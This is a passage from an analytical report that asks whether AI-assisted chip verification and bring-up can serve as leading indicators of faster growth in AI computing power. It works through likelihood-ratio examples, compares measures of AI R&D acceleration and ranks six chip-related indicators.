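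AI companies could also get more chips by taking manufacturing capacity from other products, but it is uncertain how much is left to take. Patel argues that almost none is left in phones and PCs. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025. That figure leaves out the CPUs and network chips that AI data centres also need, and the share has probably risen since, as accelerators have moved to the 3-nanometre process. But phones still brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so some logic capacity remains. Patel's argument is stronger for memory, because the four designers already used over 90% of high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025.

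Until about 2028, the case for slow growth is stronger. If the industry began 2026 with 250 to 300 EUV machines and ASML carries out its July plans, the number in use will grow by roughly 23% to 27% a year. Upgrades and a larger share for AI could make the number of AI chips grow faster than that, but AI-assisted verification can do little to affect that growth. After 2028, much depends on how many factories and machines companies order in the next year or two.

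Rapid growth in chip production would not by itself show that the chip production loop had started. TSMC and ASML attribute their expansion to customers' demand and investment, not to AI or robots that build factories faster.

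## Testing the value of this progress as a leading indicator

A leading indicator changes before the outcome it is used to forecast. Permits for new houses are an example. Builders need a permit before they start work, and each permit allows a particular house. Permit totals seldom rise without more construction following, and local governments publish them. A useful indicator has to move first, be linked to the outcome, seldom give false alarms and be measurable by outsiders. Timing is the only one of these tests that progress in verification and bring-up clearly passes as an indicator of faster growth in the computing power available for AI.

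### How verification and bring-up do on each test

Verification ends at tape-out, 18 months before the end of the production ramp in the worked 36-month schedule, so faster verification would give about a year and a half's notice. Bring-up ends nine months before the ramp does. Benchmark scores can rise much earlier, because chip companies adopt new tools slowly. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article for investors on a Chinese business site, describes a typical trial of a chip-design agent, in which fewer than ten people use it for 12 to 18 months before the company decides whether to expand. If the company then spent 36 months on a chip, volume production would come four to four and a half years after the trial began.

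The link to computing power is weaker. Until about 2028, memory, wafers and lithography machines will largely determine how many accelerators the industry can make, and releasing every chip generation earlier gives only a one-time gain in performance. Bring-up is more directly linked, because better kernels raise the utilisation of chips already in data centres.

Chip design has also produced false alarms. AlphaChip looked like a breakthrough in 2021, but no public evidence yet shows that any TPU arrived sooner because of it. NVIDIA moved to yearly releases too early for AI agents to be the reason. Most participants in the 2026 Siemens survey used AI in verification, yet most projects ran late.

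Outsiders can see benchmark scores and Siemens' survey, but companies choose which project dates to publish. Even giving evaluators generous access may not solve this. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. No evaluator seems to have published a comparable study of a chip company, where factories and suppliers would also have secrets to protect.

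### Three readings of the same progress

One reading is that faster verification brings new hardware sooner, so computing power grows faster. Huxiu reports that AI is cutting chip design from 18–24 months to less than a year, but its example, Jalapeño's nine months, leaves out the specification and everything after tape-out. Experts interviewed for the article estimate that writing and verifying the RTL can take 12 to 14 months of a two-year design. If AI did that work instantly, 10 to 12 months would remain, so cutting two years to less than one would require eliminating nearly all of that work or speeding up the other stages too. An 18-month project would be much easier to shorten to a year.

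Progress in these tools may instead reflect general coding ability, which speeds up AI software sooner than chips. Testbenches, drivers and kernels are all code. Epoch AI found that the acceleration it could measure in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. Simulators and proof engines check chip designs in a similar way. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that AI software could benefit first because it can improve while running on existing chips, without waiting for a factory.

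The progress so far fits this reading well. GPT-6 Astra learned to route circuit boards without special training, and agents have similar weaknesses in chip work and AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Planning the tests for a chip is a similar task, and it was where the best agent in DVBench most often fell short. Specialised models such as GPT-Synopsys could count against this reading if they prove far better at chip design than general models that code equally well.

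Faster verification may just move the delay to another stage. Huxiu notes that a change that looks better after synthesis is often no better after placement and routing, and that finding out can take days. An agent that proposes ten times as many changes would then mostly lengthen the queue for layout tools. Finished designs could also wait for a reviewer, a factory slot or memory.

The three readings lead to different predictions:

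| Measure | AI speeds up hardware supply | AI is better at coding in general | The delay moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware benchmark scores | Rise | Rise along with ordinary coding scores | Rise |
| AI software progress | Speeds up further once new chips arrive | Speeds up before chip projects do | Does not depend on chip projects |
| Same team's time to tape-out | Falls | Falls later than the time for software projects | Falls or stays the same |
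| Time from tape-out to volume | Falls or stays the same | No clear change | Rises as finished designs wait |
| Growth in computing power | Speeds up within about two years of faster tape-outs | Speeds up later, if at all | Does not change |

Benchmark scores would rise under all three readings, so they can't help a forecaster choose between them. The readings can also be true together. General coding ability best explains why the tools improved, and the other two concern what happens next. Until about 2028, shortages of memory and wafers make it more likely that the delay will move elsewhere than that computing power will grow faster.

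### How much one fast tape-out should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is already making chip projects much shorter. A company then announces a record tape-out. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly this supports the claim:

likelihood ratio = (chance of a fast tape-out if the claim is true) ÷ (chance of one if it is false)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

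A 20% chance that the claim is true means odds of 1 to 4. If the chance of a fast tape-out is 60% when the claim is true and 5% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 12. Observing a fast tape-out would therefore raise the odds to 12 to 4, or a 75% chance.

But 5% is too low for a company with plenty of money, experienced engineers and a partner that supplies verified blocks, as OpenAI had with Jalapeño. Such a company might have a 30% chance of a fast tape-out without AI. The ratio is then only 2, and the forecaster should raise the estimate from 20% to 33%.

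Publicity weakens the evidence further, because companies announce records and keep quiet about ordinary projects. Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of a fast tape-out without AI and a 25% chance with it. The chance that at least one has a fast tape-out to announce is 65% without AI (1 − 0.9^10) and 94% with it, so an announcement is only weak evidence that AI helped.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | New probability |
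|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fast tape-out, ignoring other causes | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% |
| The same, allowing for money and experience | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| At least one fast tape-out among ten companies | 94% | 65% | 1.45 | 27% |
| A much faster second chip from the same team | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |

All these probabilities are invented. The last case is stronger because the budget and partners stay roughly the same, but the team's added experience could still explain some of the improvement.

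A forecast of computing power should change even less. Suppose the chance that growth speeds up before 2029 is 30% if AI is shortening chip projects and 20% if it isn't. If the probability that AI is shortening them was 20% before the announcement, the overall chance was 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 20% = 22%. Raising that probability to 33% raises the overall chance to about 23%. Even certainty that AI is shortening chip projects would raise it only to 30%.

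### Direct measures of AI research

Measures of AI research show more directly whether AI is speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's findings on Anthropic. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase.

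OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research inputs (such as the use of agents), how researchers work, and what they produce. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of the results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for running and serving models (25%), which is the closest of these tasks to writing kernels for a new accelerator.

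These measures should move before the chip measures, because developers can train a new model in about three months and use it in research immediately, while a chip takes years. They seem to have done so already. METR's report of a twofold speed-up came in the same autumn as Siemens' report of 5% first-silicon success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the length of software task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double five times in the 18 months between tape-out and full volume in the worked schedule.

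For an earlier set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that task lengths were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size changes the date when agents reach a given task length by only about 3.6 months. Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, Naam calculates that the task lengths estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal results and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so agents would reach a given task length in real work about 18 months later than the benchmarks imply. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

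A change in a research measure, like a fast tape-out, can have more than one cause. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent speed-up to AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Davidson takes the twofold speed-up as evidence that a lack of computing power for experiments would not stop acceleration almost immediately, but thinks it could still do so later.

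If it did, chip measures would become more useful because they would help forecast how soon researchers get more computing power. Until then, the research measures are a better early sign that AI is speeding up its own development.

### Which measures to watch

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures for AI research, from benchmark scores to the share of spending that goes on computing. They treat tests of ability as leading indicators, but recommend combining measures because each has different weaknesses. Chip measures also work best in combination. The table ranks six by how much a clear change should affect a forecast of computing power:

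| Rank | Measure | Data source | Likely lead over volume production | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time to tape-out for the same team | Company announcements, conference talks | About 18 months | The team reuses more of its earlier design or starts counting later |
| 2 | First-silicon success | Siemens' survey, reports of new steppings | Up to nine months for one chip, often none for the survey | Companies accept worse first versions or attempt harder chips |
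| 3 | Time from first chips to volume | Company announcements, customers' deployments | Little or none, though total computing power responds later | Memory shortages hide a faster bring-up |
| 4 | Engineer-hours per design | Company records, suppliers' case studies | About 18 months, if the work was holding up tape-out | Lower effort without an earlier delivery |
| 5 | Benchmark scores | Published papers | One and a half to four and a half years | High scores on tasks unlike real projects |
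| 6 | Installed computing power | Chip sales, data-centre power | None | Growth comes from spending rather than AI |

The change in one team's time to tape-out from one chip to the next ranks first among the indicators, because keeping the team the same rules out many other explanations for a faster project, and the result still leaves time to act. OpenAI's second chip could provide an early comparison if the company publishes the dates for each stage of both projects. A shorter time matters most if the new chip is at least as complex as the old one.

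First-silicon success measures design quality, which can be poor even when tape-out is fast. But so few respondents reported it in 2026 that small changes mean little. If the 2028 survey is the same size, a rise from 5% to 8% could easily be chance, while a rise to 10% probably would not be.

The time from first chips to volume production is more directly related to growth in computing power, but AI affects less of it. Bring-up could take a month less while the company waits six months longer for memory. An outsider would see only the total time unless the company also published the date the chip was ready for volume production.

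Engineer-hours are getting harder to measure. METR (2026) had trouble repeating an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers, because more of them refused to work without AI. Time records were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. If an engineer supervises agents on three blocks during an eight-hour day, the company could record 8 hours for each block, or split the day between them and record about 2.7.

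Asking engineers how much faster they work may not help. In METR's (2026) survey of AI's effect on people's work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

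A better method is to compare two models on the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, and random assignment meant that experience should not favour either group. A chip company could run the same kind of comparison by planting bugs in a block from an old project and counting how many each group finds. The result would still apply to one task rather than a whole schedule.

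Benchmark scores rank low as leading indicators, even though they change long before computing power does. As Chan and colleagues explain, they can show that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. Even if the success rate on DVBench rose from 21% to 80%, the remaining failures might include the blocks that delay a real chip.

Installed computing power ranks last because it is the outcome itself. Forecasters still need it to check whether the other measures predicted anything.

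Spending on agents is another possible measure. Huxiu reports that the chip maker ADI pays ChipAgents a fixed $5 million a year plus usage fees, which are expected to rise from under $5 million to about $20 million. The higher figure is roughly what ADI spends with one large EDA supplier. Such spending is good evidence that a company finds agents useful, but not that its chips arrive sooner.

### Evidence that would settle more of the question

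Strong evidence would combine results from before and after tape-out. At least three companies with different design partners would have to cut the time from specification to volume production by a third, compared with an earlier chip from the same team. The new chips would have to be at least as complex, reuse a similar share of old work and need no more steppings than the earlier ones. Total computing power would then have to grow faster than spending and new factory capacity could explain.

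The later measures are essential. In the likelihood example, when one team completed its second chip faster, the chance that AI shortens chip projects rose from 20% to 60%. Results from two more companies would count for less, because all three might use the same factory and EDA tools. If the likelihood ratios for those results were 3 and 2, the chance would reach 90%. But the forecast chance of faster growth in computing power would still be only 29% until there was evidence that the chips were arriving in volume sooner.

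Suppose benchmark scores keep rising and most companies use agents throughout their projects, but the same teams take as long as before to reach volume production, first-silicon success stays near 5%, and chips don't become more complex any faster than they used to. That would count against acceleration through verification. The condition about complexity matters because companies might otherwise be spending the time they save on more ambitious designs. If tape-outs came sooner but finished designs waited longer for wafers or memory, that would suggest the delay had moved. Neither result would rule out rapid progress in AI software.

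It is too early to conclude much from a lack of visible acceleration. A company that began a 36-month project with the best agents of late 2026 would tape out in mid-2028 and reach full volume in late 2029. Running a 12-to-18-month trial first would delay full volume to late 2030 or the first half of 2031.
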